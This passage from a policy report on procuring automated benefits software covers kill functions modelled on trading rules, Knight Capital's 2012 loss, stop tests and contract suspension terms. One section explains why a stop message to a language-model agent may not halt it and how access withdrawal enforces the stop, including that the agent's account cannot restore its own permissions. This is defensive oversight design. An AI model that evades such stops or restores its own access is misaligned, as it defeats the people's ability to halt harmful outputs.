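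Night cover is the most expensive demand. Keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes about five full-time staff once holidays and illness are included. The agency may not need that engineer if its duty officer can hold the letters and withdraw the software's access to the queue, because the vendor can then investigate the next working day. It is therefore cheaper for a small vendor to give the buyer the means to stop the process than to promise to stop it on the buyer's behalf.

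The timing of the questions also affects the cost. Agencies can hold a market consultation before the tender to find out which demands vendors can meet and at what price. Article 40 of the European Union's directive expressly allows this. They can then ask all bidders for short written answers, and ask only the two or three leading bidders for logs and a demonstration. For purchases below the legal thresholds or through an existing framework agreement, the Open Contracting Partnership recommends concentrating on essentials such as standard compliance documents and clear support commitments.

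New vendors can't offer a past suspension as proof, because no customer has ever suspended their product. Buyers can solve this by accepting a fresh test instead, which may soon be legally safer too. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* reports that the draft regulation would restrict unjustified demands for prior public-sector experience.

Buyers could share the remaining work by having a central purchasing body hold the vendor's test logs for each product version. Each municipality would then check only its local arrangements, at almost no cost to the vendor. The UK Act already requires authorities to consider the barriers that small and medium-sized companies face and whether they can be reduced.

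### The kill function in automated trading

Financial markets have had rules of this kind for years. Trading algorithms send thousands of orders to exchanges without anyone approving each one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires the firms that run them to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise they could not cancel only the faulty ones.

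The regulation requires compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function at all times, or to be in contact with someone who does. Firms must have a policy on when to use it, and must periodically test their contact procedures outside trading hours so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Every year they must test whether their controls, including the kill function, withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm that buys its software from someone else remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements.

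ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms to use a combination of procedures and switches instead of a single button, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset. The benefits agency could adopt this rule unchanged. Its stop might consist of a command to the letter program and a phone call to the print contractor, as long as one person's decision triggers both.

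The American trading firm Knight Capital shows what can happen without these arrangements. On 1 August 2012, it lost control of the software that passed its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the facts. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders switched that function on. It no longer recognised when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

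The software produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders within about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool could not block orders and did not display the limits that Knight had exceeded.

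Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. They looked for the cause while the software was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC also pointed to cheaper ways of preventing the loss, such as having a second person check the installation, so the case doesn't prove that a kill function was the only remedy. But if the trades came at a steady rate, a halt after five minutes would have prevented about eight-ninths of them. The main lesson for the benefits agency is to stop the process before diagnosing the fault.

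A legal requirement does not guarantee good practice either. After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls, which block faulty orders before they reach an exchange. ESMA reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their implementation and governance often differed and were not always robust.

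### Where the comparison with public services breaks down

Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop. When a benefits agency sends wrong debt letters, the people who receive them suffer most of the harm, and the agency may even collect more money for a while. A public body therefore has a weaker incentive to find out whether its stop works, which is a good reason to have outside observers at the test.

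Halting a benefits system can leave people without rent money, whereas cancelling an unfilled trading order usually does little harm to others. The trading rules do address a version of this problem, since they require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading and to have other arrangements for managing their outstanding orders. The equivalent in a benefits office is to check that, when the system stops, payments continue and staff can handle urgent cases by hand.

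An unexecuted order is also easier to find than the agency's outputs, because it sits in an electronic system under an identifier. The outputs turn into paper in a contractor's warehouse, a score in the housing office's records or a phone call from a debt collector. A test limited to computer screens will miss some of these.

The agency has more time than Knight did. Knight had enormous losses after 45 minutes, whereas a debt letter may sit in a queue overnight. A human decision that would be far too slow in trading can be fast enough for letters, particularly with a hold period.

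### Running the stop test

The agency should test the entire process before it goes live. The trading rules require firms to run their stress tests without affecting live systems, and the agency should likewise try double volumes on a separate copy of the software. But a test on a copy won't show whether the real stop command freezes the wrong print queue, so the agency also needs a smaller test on the real route, using dummy cases whose letters the contractor sets aside at its loading door.

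Someone outside both the vendor and the overpayments team should lead the test. It could run as follows:

1. **Set the scenario.** The test leader places 300 dummy cases along the route. When the test begins, 120 are waiting for a score, 90 are in the agency's letter queue, 60 are in a file at the print contractor, and 30 are with a software agent that emails employers about missing payslips.
2. **Ring the person on duty.** At six on a Friday evening, a caseworker reports twelve misread payslips to the duty officer, who has to decide what to do and order the stop from an ordinary work account. The vendor's staff may watch but not help.
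3. **Keep the clock.** Observers write down when the call came, when the officer ordered the stop, when the screen confirmed it, and when the last output reached its point of effect.
4. **Look for anything still moving.** One observer stands at the contractor's loading door. Others check the housing office's records, the deductions system and the agent's outgoing mail.
5. **Work without the system.** Caseworkers process ten urgent cases by hand, and a finance officer confirms that ordinary benefit payments are still going out.
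6. **Restart.** Someone without restart authority tries to resume the process and should fail. The proper approver then restarts it with a small batch, and observers account for all 300 cases.
7. **Remove the dummy cases.** A second person confirms that none remain.

Mistakes in the last step can be expensive. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

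The pass marks should depend on how much time the agency has. If letters wait eight hours before posting, paying for a halt within one second would be wasteful, but a system that cuts off payments instantly may need one. The agency should set the marks before the test, because people become more lenient once they have seen the result.

### A failed test with "stopped" on the screen

In this invented result, the duty officer did everything right.

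| Check | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Officer orders the stop within 15 minutes of the call | 9 minutes | Pass |
| Screen | Shows "stopped" within 1 minute of the order | 20 seconds | Pass |
| Letters | None reaches the loading door more than 5 minutes after the order | 60 letters, the last after 31 minutes | Fail |
| Linked systems | The housing office receives no new scores after 5 minutes | None | Pass |
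| Software agent | No email leaves after 1 minute | 14 emails, the last after 25 minutes | Fail |
| Payments | All ordinary payments continue | All continued | Pass |
| Manual fallback | Staff finish 10 urgent cases in 2 hours | 95 minutes | Pass |
| Restart | Only the approver can restart, and no case is lost or duplicated | 4 people would have received two letters | Fail |

The process passed five of the eight checks, and the vendor could truthfully report that its software stopped in 20 seconds. But 74 of the 300 cases, about a quarter, produced a letter or an email after the time allowed for a pass. The agency should treat the checks on letters and agents as compulsory and refuse acceptance, regardless of the average score.

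The letters went out because the contractor already had the file and the stop command did not reach its machines. The agency could require the contractor to wait for a release code before loading the van. Counting the emails may understate their harm, since an employer could learn from any one of them that a member of staff is under investigation for an overpayment. Duplicate letters went out because the software restarted from the beginning of a batch instead of where it had stopped. The vendor needs to fix that fault, which nobody would have found if the test had ended when the screen showed "stopped".

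### Stopping the agent from outside the model

The agent went on sending emails because the stop button only sent it a message telling it to stop. A language model receives such a message as one more input, so it might misread it or complete its current task first. It may also have already passed part of the work to another program. The tender should therefore require a stop that works even if the model doesn't act on the message.

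Access rights are a practical way to enforce a stop. The agent needs an account to send emails or add letters to the queue. When the duty officer orders a stop, the agency's own access system withdraws that account's permissions, and the mail server and letter queue refuse whatever the agent sends next. The agent can keep trying without affecting anyone. In the test, staff should deliberately leave the agent running after the stop while observers check the server's log for refused attempts.

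Disabling an agent's account may not stop it immediately. Many systems give a program a digital pass that stays valid for a fixed time, often an hour, and don't check again until the pass expires, so the agent can keep using a pass it already holds. Bidders should be able to explain whether the receiving system checks every request or how quickly it can cancel a pass.

Trading offers a close precedent. Some firms let clients send orders to an exchange under the firm's own trading code. The European Commission's regulation requires every such order to pass through controls that the firm sets, and only the firm may change the limits. The firm must also be able to stop a client's orders. The client's algorithm can't switch off these controls because they are in the firm's system. Similarly, the agent's account must not be able to restore its own permissions.

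Withdrawing access abruptly can leave work half done, such as a debt on the ledger with no letter to explain it. Staff need a list of these cases before the restart. The agency also needs separate accounts for separate tasks, since if the same account sends debt letters and pays benefits, stopping one will stop the other. Separate accounts are easy to request in a tender and often expensive to add later. The agent can usually keep its permission to read files during a stop, which helps engineers find the fault.

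### When to repeat the test

Knight's old function lost its ability to stop in 2005, when the firm moved the code that counted completed trades. Knight did not retest the function, which it was no longer using, and the fault stayed hidden for seven years. It is hard to persuade a busy office to retest after a change that seems harmless, so the triggers for retesting should be in writing.

Public buyers can adapt ESMA's guidance to trading firms on when to retest algorithms. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting when a firm changes an algorithm's decision rules, uses it in new markets, alters thresholds or kill-switch logic, replaces an outside provider or data feed, or retrains a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a significant, untested change. For the benefits agency, the corresponding events would include a new model version,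 a new print contractor, another office receiving the scores, and any new permission for the agent.

The agency should also repeat the full test after repairing any failure and at least once a year, as trading firms must do with their continuity arrangements. A repair can break something that worked before, so repeating only the failed check isn't enough. A real suspension can replace the annual test if somebody recorded the times and looked for outputs that were still moving after the stop.

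A single pass is weak evidence. Even after ten passes in a row, the stop could still fail as often as about one time in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. The agency can't ask its duty officer to halt the letters every week, but software can run the technical part of the test overnight on dummy cases, and sixty clean runs would lower that limit to about 5%. The human part needs fewer repeats and little preparation. A phone call to the duty officer on a random Saturday each quarter will show whether anyone answers and whether the account still works.

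## Writing suspension into the contract

A successful stop test shows what the vendor, the print contractor and the duty officer managed on one Friday evening. If the benefits agency wants the same result two years later, when the vendor may have new owners and a different night engineer, the contract must require the vendor to deliver it. European public bodies and US federal agencies can each start from a published text. The European text requires a way to stop the system but gives the buyer no express right to suspend its use. The US text gives the government that right but doesn't specify who exercises it.

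### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) form a schedule that a public body can attach to its contract. Using them is voluntary, and according to a disclaimer on the first page, they are a working document and not an official position. They turn many of the AI Act's requirements into the supplier's promises to the buyer. This is useful now because the Act's own high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so an agency that attaches the clauses to a contract in January 2027 can insist on a stop function eleven months earlier. The annex describing the system expressly allows the clauses to cover software that isn't AI under the Act, so a buyer of a system like MiDAS could use them too.

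Article 7, on human oversight, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The wording is almost the same as the Act's, and like the Act it doesn't specify who those people are or how quickly the system must halt. Those details belong in Annex F, which contains only a sentence asking the buyer to describe the oversight measures, followed by an empty space. The paragraph that makes Annex F binding is optional, so a busy buyer could strike it out and still have a contract that looks complete.

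The clauses give the buyer no right to suspend use of the system. The word "suspend" appears once, where the Commission bars the supplier from suspending its own obligations during a dispute about audit fees. A supplier that has reason to think its system doesn't conform must correct it immediately and tell the buyer, but the clauses don't require it to hold letters in the meantime.

An agency can stop using a spreadsheet program without permission, but suspending the overpayment software may raise two problems, which an express right in the contract removes. The software may run on the vendor's servers and send files straight to the print contractor, so stopping it takes work by the vendor, and the vendor needs a duty to do that work at night. The contract may also commit the agency to a minimum number of cases a month, so a long suspension would put the agency in breach.

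Under the clauses, "delivery" happens when the supplier tells the buyer that the system is ready, so an agency that wants the system to pass a stop test before going live has to write its own acceptance condition. The supplier may not charge extra for work under the clauses unless the parties agree otherwise, so if Annex F requires an engineer on call at weekends, bidders need to see the completed annex before they price their bids.

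### Whether a template should fill in the blanks

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, has criticised the clauses since their first version in 2023, calling them "primarily an empty regulatory shell". *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* explains that the clauses leave every substantive requirement to an annex or to technical standards that did not yet exist. A buyer with little expertise will then either point to a standard, once there is one, or ask the bidders what they propose. Either way, the buyer accepts rules that somebody else wrote, probably to suit vendors. A buyer skilled enough to fill in the annexes would hardly need the template. Sanchez-Graells also worries that buyers will think the template has dealt with the problem.

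He thinks the 2025 update changed little, and the commentary published with it did not help buyers complete the annexes. He asks for a library of developed options for each annex. In the longer run, he would take the matter out of contracts and have an independent authority approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them.

The Commission, quoted by Sanchez-Graells, defends the clauses by saying that buyers must adapt them to each contract. The clauses also deliberately omit acceptance, payment and liability, because the buyer's main agreement should already cover those. This defence has merit, because the right time for a halt depends on what the software does. A template that set a single time would be wrong for most buyers, and some would copy it without noticing.

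But that only justifies leaving the values blank, and the Commission could still print the fields. Every buyer of a high-risk system needs to write down which role may order a stop, who covers for that role, how long the halt may take, which outputs must stop and which functions must continue. A blank line labelled "Role that may suspend use, and deputy" would suit a village or a city of two million, and a buyer who left it blank would at least know that the information was missing. Sanchez-Graells seems to be right on this point, and the remedy is much smaller than a new regulator.

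### The US clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs large purchasing schemes for the US federal government. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause on AI, numbered 552.239-7001, as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A narrower draft followed on 17 June, and GSA issued the final text at the end of September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
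|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI capabilities in general | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Right to suspend | Until performance issues are "satisfactorily addressed" | The same | "At any time" |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
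| Companies further up the chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four kinds of company | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

GSA issued the final text of the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its regulation that it can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, although officials could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers products including chatbots, agentic systems and document tools built on a language model. It does not apply to models that a contractor uses only inside its own business. It overrides the vendor's terms of service and click-through agreements.

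The new suspension clause, quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), reads: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". Under the earlier wording, a vendor could have argued that suspension required a performance issue, and an agency with twelve misread payslips and a suspicion might have had to prove one. The final wording removes that limit, but it also removes a rough condition for restarting. Before, somebody had to be satisfied that the problem was fixed, though the drafts never named that person. Robodebt's pause in 2017 shows how much a restart condition can matter.

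The right to suspend also covers less than it did. In March the government could suspend "the AI System", while the final sentence refers to the language model. If an American benefits office bought the overpayment software, the model that reads the payslips would probably be covered, but the program that scores claims may not be a language model, and the letter queue certainly isn't one. A contractor could comply fully by switching off the payslip reader while the queue kept producing letters from yesterday's scores.

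The June draft had a better answer to this, perhaps by accident. It defined the language model system to include the environment around the model, down to "associated workflows". The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, asked GSA to delete that definition because it swept in ordinary search tools and databases (*Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment*, 2026). The definition was probably too wide for everything the clause regulates, but it is about right for what should halt when an official says stop, and other buyers could borrow it for that purpose alone.

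The duties on human oversight are mostly about information. The March draft required contractors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". Its list of minimum features covered summaries of the system's intermediate steps, records of which model handled a request, and the sources the system retrieved. These features help with tracing but don't provide a way to intervene. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology writer's paragraph-by-paragraph reading, the final version calls for similar summaries to the extent that the system records such information. If the vendor can't yet produce them, it may offer an interim substitute and make its best efforts to build the rest. A duty officer could use such a summary to decide whether to stop the letters, but would still need a way to stop them.

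The cap on decommissioning costs doesn't help with a suspension either, because it applies only after the government has terminated an order for cause. On a $2 million order, the contractor would then owe at most $500,000 towards removing the system.

### Which official is "the Government"?

If a contract gives the right to suspend to "the Government", it is unclear who can use that right at half past five on a Friday. The March draft defined the term as any entity allowed to buy through GSA, which covers many organisations but names no individual. In US federal contracting, the contracting officer has the power to direct the contractor, and a careful vendor would wait to hear from that officer before switching off a public service. Contracting officers are seldom on call at weekends, and the one responsible for this contract may not know that the payslip reader exists.

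The older stop-work clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation is more precise. It lets the contracting officer order a contractor, in writing, to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days. By the end of that period, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work, and the contractor can claim a price adjustment if the stoppage raised its costs. GSA could have attached similar details to its new right.

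An agency can close the gap without waiting for GSA. At the start of the contract, the contracting officer can write a one-page letter saying that the vendor must suspend the process if the duty officer or the overpayments manager orders it to. The vendor countersigns the letter and gives it to its night desk. The letter shows who has the authority to suspend, which the right to suspend does not do by itself, and an auditor can check it in a minute.

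Recording who used the right to suspend, and why, could also help limit its political use. The final clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", alongside bias and safety. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that nobody can be sure what the phrase means and that it could become code for rejecting content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause much less open to political use than the drafts, though it still leaves an official some room to coerce a vendor. A right to suspend at any time without giving a name or reason adds to that room. Requiring a signature and a one-sentence explanation would add almost no work for an official acting honestly.

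### What vendors objected to

Companies objected to the June draft mainly because it made them responsible for other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to federal agencies, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only integrate or use a language model. It said they cannot force the developer to accept new terms, disclose the model's intermediate steps or stop its staff from reviewing content. The Coalition wanted a safe harbour for contractors whose supplier refuses to cooperate. BSA also complained that contractors cannot "flow up" duties to the developer. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called some of these duties unworkable for companies that publish their model weights and asked for a phased start.

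Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), of the law firm Jenner & Block, acknowledged in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft did not fully resolve the burden of making outside AI providers comply. GSA partly eased this burden in the final clause, which passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data and requires the main contractor to use best efforts in vetting them.

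The objection is convincing for disclosure, since a small integrator can't make a large AI company reveal how its model reached an answer. It is much weaker for suspension, because the integrator doesn't need the developer's help to stop sending it payslips. The integrator can close its own connection to the model, and any output that arrives later won't be used. A buyer can therefore accept a safe harbour for information the vendor cannot get and still insist on a strict duty to halt.

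Cost is a fairer complaint. PSC warned of burdens that could be disproportionate, and a duty to answer the phone at all hours is such a burden for a small company. As with the tender, the agency can avoid most of that burden by holding the controls itself.

### What the White House memoranda add

The two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget bind agencies, while the GSA clause binds contractors. If a federal benefits office's high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices in M-25-21, the memorandum requires the office to stop using it. If a language model is involved, the clause also gives the office a right to stop. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use, with written reasons, so a vendor can't assume that every high-impact system has a working arrangement for human intervention.

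M-25-22, on buying AI, tells agencies to communicate clear and specific requirements to vendors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement quoted this passage to argue that the draft clause's scope was too vague. The passage equally supports naming the people who may order a suspension. Vendors should welcome this, because an engineer with a list of names is in a safer position than one who has to guess who has the authority.

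Australia and Canada also place requirements on agencies. Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government makes agencies designate accountable officials. They are a good place to start when looking for someone with stop authority, although being accountable for a system is different from being able to halt it at night. Unlike the American texts, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to have contingency plans or backup systems in case a higher-impact system is unavailable. The directive also preserves the government's right to access and test proprietary components, which would help in finding the fault afterwards.

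### Draft terms for the overpayment system

None of these texts covers roles, suspension, payment and restart together, so the buyer has to write some of the terms. The draft below is for the benefits agency. It is in plain language, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to national law and the rest of the contract.

1. **Who may order a suspension.** The agency's overpayments manager, head of service quality and duty officer may each order one, alone. The vendor's duty engineer carries it out after ringing back on the agency's registered number. If a named person has left, whoever now holds the role may give the order.
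2. **What halts, and how fast.** Within ten minutes of the call back, the vendor stops all scores and letter files from leaving its systems. Ordinary benefit payments continue.
3. **Disputes come later.** The person giving the order states a reason in one sentence. The vendor may challenge it afterwards, but may not delay the halt.
4. **Good faith.** Neither side owes a penalty for a suspension that the person ordering it honestly believed was needed, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.
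5. **Payment.** The agency goes on paying the fixed monthly fee during the suspension. The parties settle who bears it once they know the cause.
6. **Upstream suppliers.** The vendor keeps the ability to disconnect any outside model without that supplier's consent. It passes on any notice of withdrawal or change within one working day.
7. **Restart.** The system stays off, including after updates and reboots, until the head of service quality approves the restart in writing.
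8. **Remedies.** If the halt is late, the vendor pays the cost of correcting every letter that left after the deadline. After two late halts in a year, the agency may terminate.

The first term gives the power to suspend to a role rather than a named person, which would have prevented the 900 letters that went out while the agency's registered contact was between jobs. The call back protects the vendor against hoax requests.

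The print contractor needs a shorter version of the same terms, because the vendor's ten-minute limit covers only the vendor's own systems. In the failed stop test, all the late letters came from the contractor's file. One page would be enough to set out the same three roles, a phone number for the dispatch room and a promise not to load the van without a release code.

### Listed events or an open right

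The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, uses defined suspension events in its sample AI clauses, whereas GSA's wording allows suspension "at any time". A list is fairer to the vendor, which can price the risk, and it gives a nervous manager a clause to cite. But someone has to think of every event in advance. Income averaging would probably not have been on anybody's list in 2015, and a manager who suspects an unlisted fault has to argue that it fits a listed event before suspending the process.

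The draft above therefore doesn't limit the reasons for suspension, but a list of causes is still useful for settling payment. The contract can name the events that make a suspension the vendor's responsibility, such as an update the agency never accepted, a misread document format that the vendor had promised to support, or missing logs. It can also name events that make it the agency's responsibility, such as a change in the law or a fault in the agency's own letter program. The manager doesn't have to consult the list before stopping anything, since it is for the finance department to use a month later.

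### Paying during a suspension

Suppose the agency pays €25,000 a month for hosting and support and €5 for each case scored. During a suspension no cases are scored, so the per-case charge automatically falls to zero. The dispute is over the monthly fee, which comes to about €833 a day.

If the agency stops paying the vendor as soon as the system is suspended, the vendor has a reason to resist every suspension, and a small company might struggle to pay the engineers looking for the fault. If the agency keeps paying regardless, the vendor has little reason to hurry. Under the draft, the agency keeps paying at first, because nobody yet knows who is at fault, and any adjustment comes later. If a twenty-day suspension turns out to be the vendor's responsibility, the agency deducts about €16,700 from later invoices. If the fault was in the agency's letter program, the vendor keeps the money. If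 nobody can tell who was responsible, the two might split the amount.

A vendor could reasonably object that an open right to suspend, combined with a refund, would let the agency use suspension to renegotiate the price. The good-faith term partly addresses this, since suspending a system to win a discount isn't honest. A time limit addresses more of it by requiring the agency to restart the system or end the contract after, say, 90 days, as under the American stop-work clause. Without a limit, the agency could effectively terminate the contract without having to justify or pay for it.

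The good-faith term also has to override penalties elsewhere in the contract. Many service contracts promise that the system will be available 99.5% of the time, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Suspending the system from Friday evening to Monday morning takes about 60 hours, so availability drops to about 92% and the vendor owes a penalty for following the agency's instructions. The engineer's manager may then be reluctant to agree the next time the duty officer calls. Suspended hours should not count as downtime if the agency ordered the suspension. Without that condition, a vendor could relabel its own breakdowns as suspensions.

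The agency's minimum-volume commitments and the position of the vendor's own staff need the same treatment. The contract can oblige the vendor to instruct its staff in writing to obey a suspension order, although a contract between two organisations can't stop the vendor from disciplining an engineer who obeyed one.

### Restart and remedies

The restart term is there to stop vendors from switching a system back on as soon as they have repaired it. The EU model clauses require a supplier that finds a fault to bring the system back into conformity immediately, and an engineer who has just done so would naturally restart it. With the debt letters, that would send out a weekend's backlog before anybody had checked the cases. The vendor's job should end with a short report of the cause and a successful run on the files that went wrong, and the agency should then decide when to restart the system.

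But in fairness to the vendor, the agency should have to respond to that report within five working days, either by approving the restart or by explaining what is still missing. If the agency misses the deadline, the fixed fee becomes payable whatever the cause, but the system must not restart without approval.

A fixed amount per late letter is easier to enforce than a claim for damages. Suppose it costs the agency €12 to ring someone, withdraw a wrong letter and correct the account. Sixty late letters would cost the vendor €720, which it would probably pay without involving a lawyer. If 4,750 went out, the bill would be €57,000, which would give the vendor a financial reason to employ a night engineer. The amount per letter should be close to the real cost, because courts in some countries refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the buyer's interest. The contract should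 also cap the total, perhaps at a quarter of the annual fee, or small companies won't bid.

This money goes to the agency. The people who received the letters are not parties to the contract, and what they can claim depends on public law. The agency could still commit in the contract to spending the payment on correcting their accounts.

### When somebody else stops the process

Someone other than the agency can also order a suspension. In 2026 the US government twice interrupted the use of a large AI company's models, and most of the affected customers had no part in either decision.

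In the first episode, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's alert *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Department of Defense gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that its models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance on that scale threatened basic liberties. The department held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. The dispute ended with an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company challenged that order in court.

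Both positions have some merit for an ordinary public buyer. A vendor often knows better than its customer what a model can't do, and an agency might be grateful for a supplier that refuses to let software cut off benefits unchecked. But voters can't remove a vendor, and the public doesn't really control a service that halts whenever a company revises its usage policy.

GSA sided firmly with the department in its March draft, which appeared soon after the dispute. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. As Pullin and colleagues report, GSA removed both provisions in June and limited the licence to the purposes in the contract. That seems a sensible approach for benefits software as well. The agency and the vendor would agree in advance what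 the system is for, the vendor would promise not to withdraw it for those uses, and either side could refuse any other use.

The second episode was the export-control order of June 2026, described at the start of the report. It led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone until 1 July, and customers had no terms to negotiate and no counterparty.

The two episodes call for different fallbacks. In June, an agency could have switched to another model from the same company, because only two models were affected. After the earlier order, a federal agency could not have done this, because it had to stop using all of the company's technology. A vendor that offers an older version of the same model as its backup covers only the June case. The agency needs at least one fallback that doesn't depend on the same supplier, even if that means having staff read the payslips themselves.

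### Notice and fallback

How much warning an agency can get depends on who is stopping the process.

| Who stops it | Warning the agency can expect | What to put in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, because it has found a fault | Little or none | An immediate call to the duty officer, a list of affected cases, and no effect on benefit payments |
| The vendor, over an unpaid bill or a disputed use | As long as the contract says | Sixty days' written notice, and no suspension while the parties are in dispute |
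| An upstream supplier retiring a model | Often a couple of months | Notice passed on within one working day, and both models available side by side for 30 days |
| A government | Possibly none | A call the same day, a fallback from another supplier, and a refund of fees paid in advance |

The agency should want the vendor to stop the system quickly when it finds a fault. If the vendor notices the payslip error at midnight, it should be free to hold the letters without waiting for the agency's consent, but not the payments, for the same reason that the agency's own stops control letters and payments separately.

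The EU model clauses bar the supplier from suspending its obligations over a disputed audit fee. A buyer can extend this rule to every disputed invoice.

Planned retirements are the easiest to manage. Under the GSA clause, the contractor is to use reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days for a major version or 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor has five business days to pass on the news. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that used all five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, leaving 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day comparison and a repeat of the stop test, provided the agency has its test cases ready. Zava also noticed that OpenAI was closing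 its own evaluation tools on the same day in November, so a customer could have lost its testing tools when it needed them.

Five business days is far too long for a vendor to take to notify an agency that its model has suddenly been withdrawn, because by then the agency will have found out from its own queue. The draft above sets a limit of one working day, and if the withdrawal is unplanned, the vendor should phone the duty officer as soon as it knows.

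Most contracts excuse a party that fails to perform because of events outside its control, and a government order is a standard example. Under such a clause, the vendor would owe the agency nothing while an order made the model unavailable. The agency can accept that the vendor isn't to blame and still limit the excuse to supplying that model. The contract should still require the vendor to notify the agency, hand over the unfinished cases and start the fallback, because the order doesn't prevent the vendor from doing these things.

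The agency should also work out how much work the fallback can handle. Suppose the software reads 3,000 payslips each working day and staff can read 300 by hand. After fifteen working days without the model, 40,500 payslips are waiting. If the restored system can read 3,300 a day, only 300 more than arrive, clearing the backlog takes another 135 working days, or more than six months. For overpayment checks, the agency might let old cases wait or drop the smallest. It can't do that with new benefit claims, so it would need to buy extra capacity for the weeks after a restart. That capacity is much cheaper to agree in the original contract than in the week when every other customer of the same model is also asking for it.

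## Suspension records and audit

Under the draft terms for the overpayment system, the vendor must halt within ten minutes and pay for any letters sent after that. The agency can't enforce either term if the two sides later disagree about when the ten minutes began. A suspension record helps settle such disputes. It also lets an auditor judge whether the agency could have stopped the system sooner.

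The record below is for an invented suspension. On Tuesday 9 March 2027, a payroll company changed the layout of its payslips, and the vendor's software began to read each one as two.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Wednesday 10 March, 15:20: a caseworker reports two payslips with doubled wages | How many letters left after somebody could have acted |
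| Who was told | Overpayments manager, Wednesday 15:25. On Friday, the manager at 17:34 (no answer) and the duty officer at 17:50 | Whether the warning reached someone with stop authority, and how quickly |
| Who decided | Duty officer, Friday 12 March, 17:58 | Whether that person held the authority at that moment |
| Reason | "Twelve payslips read twice, all from one payroll company, cause unknown" | Whether the officer had to stop or chose to |
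| Scope | All debt letters, and scoring of claims with that payslip format; benefit payments continued | Whether the stop was wide enough, and no wider than it needed to be |
| Stop took hold | Print contractor, 18:00; vendor, 18:07 | Whether each company met its deadline |
| Cases already affected | 131 wrong letters posted since Wednesday morning; 81 more held | How much harm the fault did, and who is owed a correction |
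| Notices | Print contractor, 17:59; vendor, 18:01; housing office, Monday 09:15 | Whether anybody else was still relying on wrong scores |
| Corrections | All 131 debts cancelled by noon on Tuesday 16 March; nine people had paid and received refunds | Whether the agency repaired the harm as well as ending it |
| Restart approval | Head of service quality, with a lawyer's signature, Tuesday 16 March, 14:00, after the software read all 212 payslips correctly | Whether anybody checked that the fault had gone |

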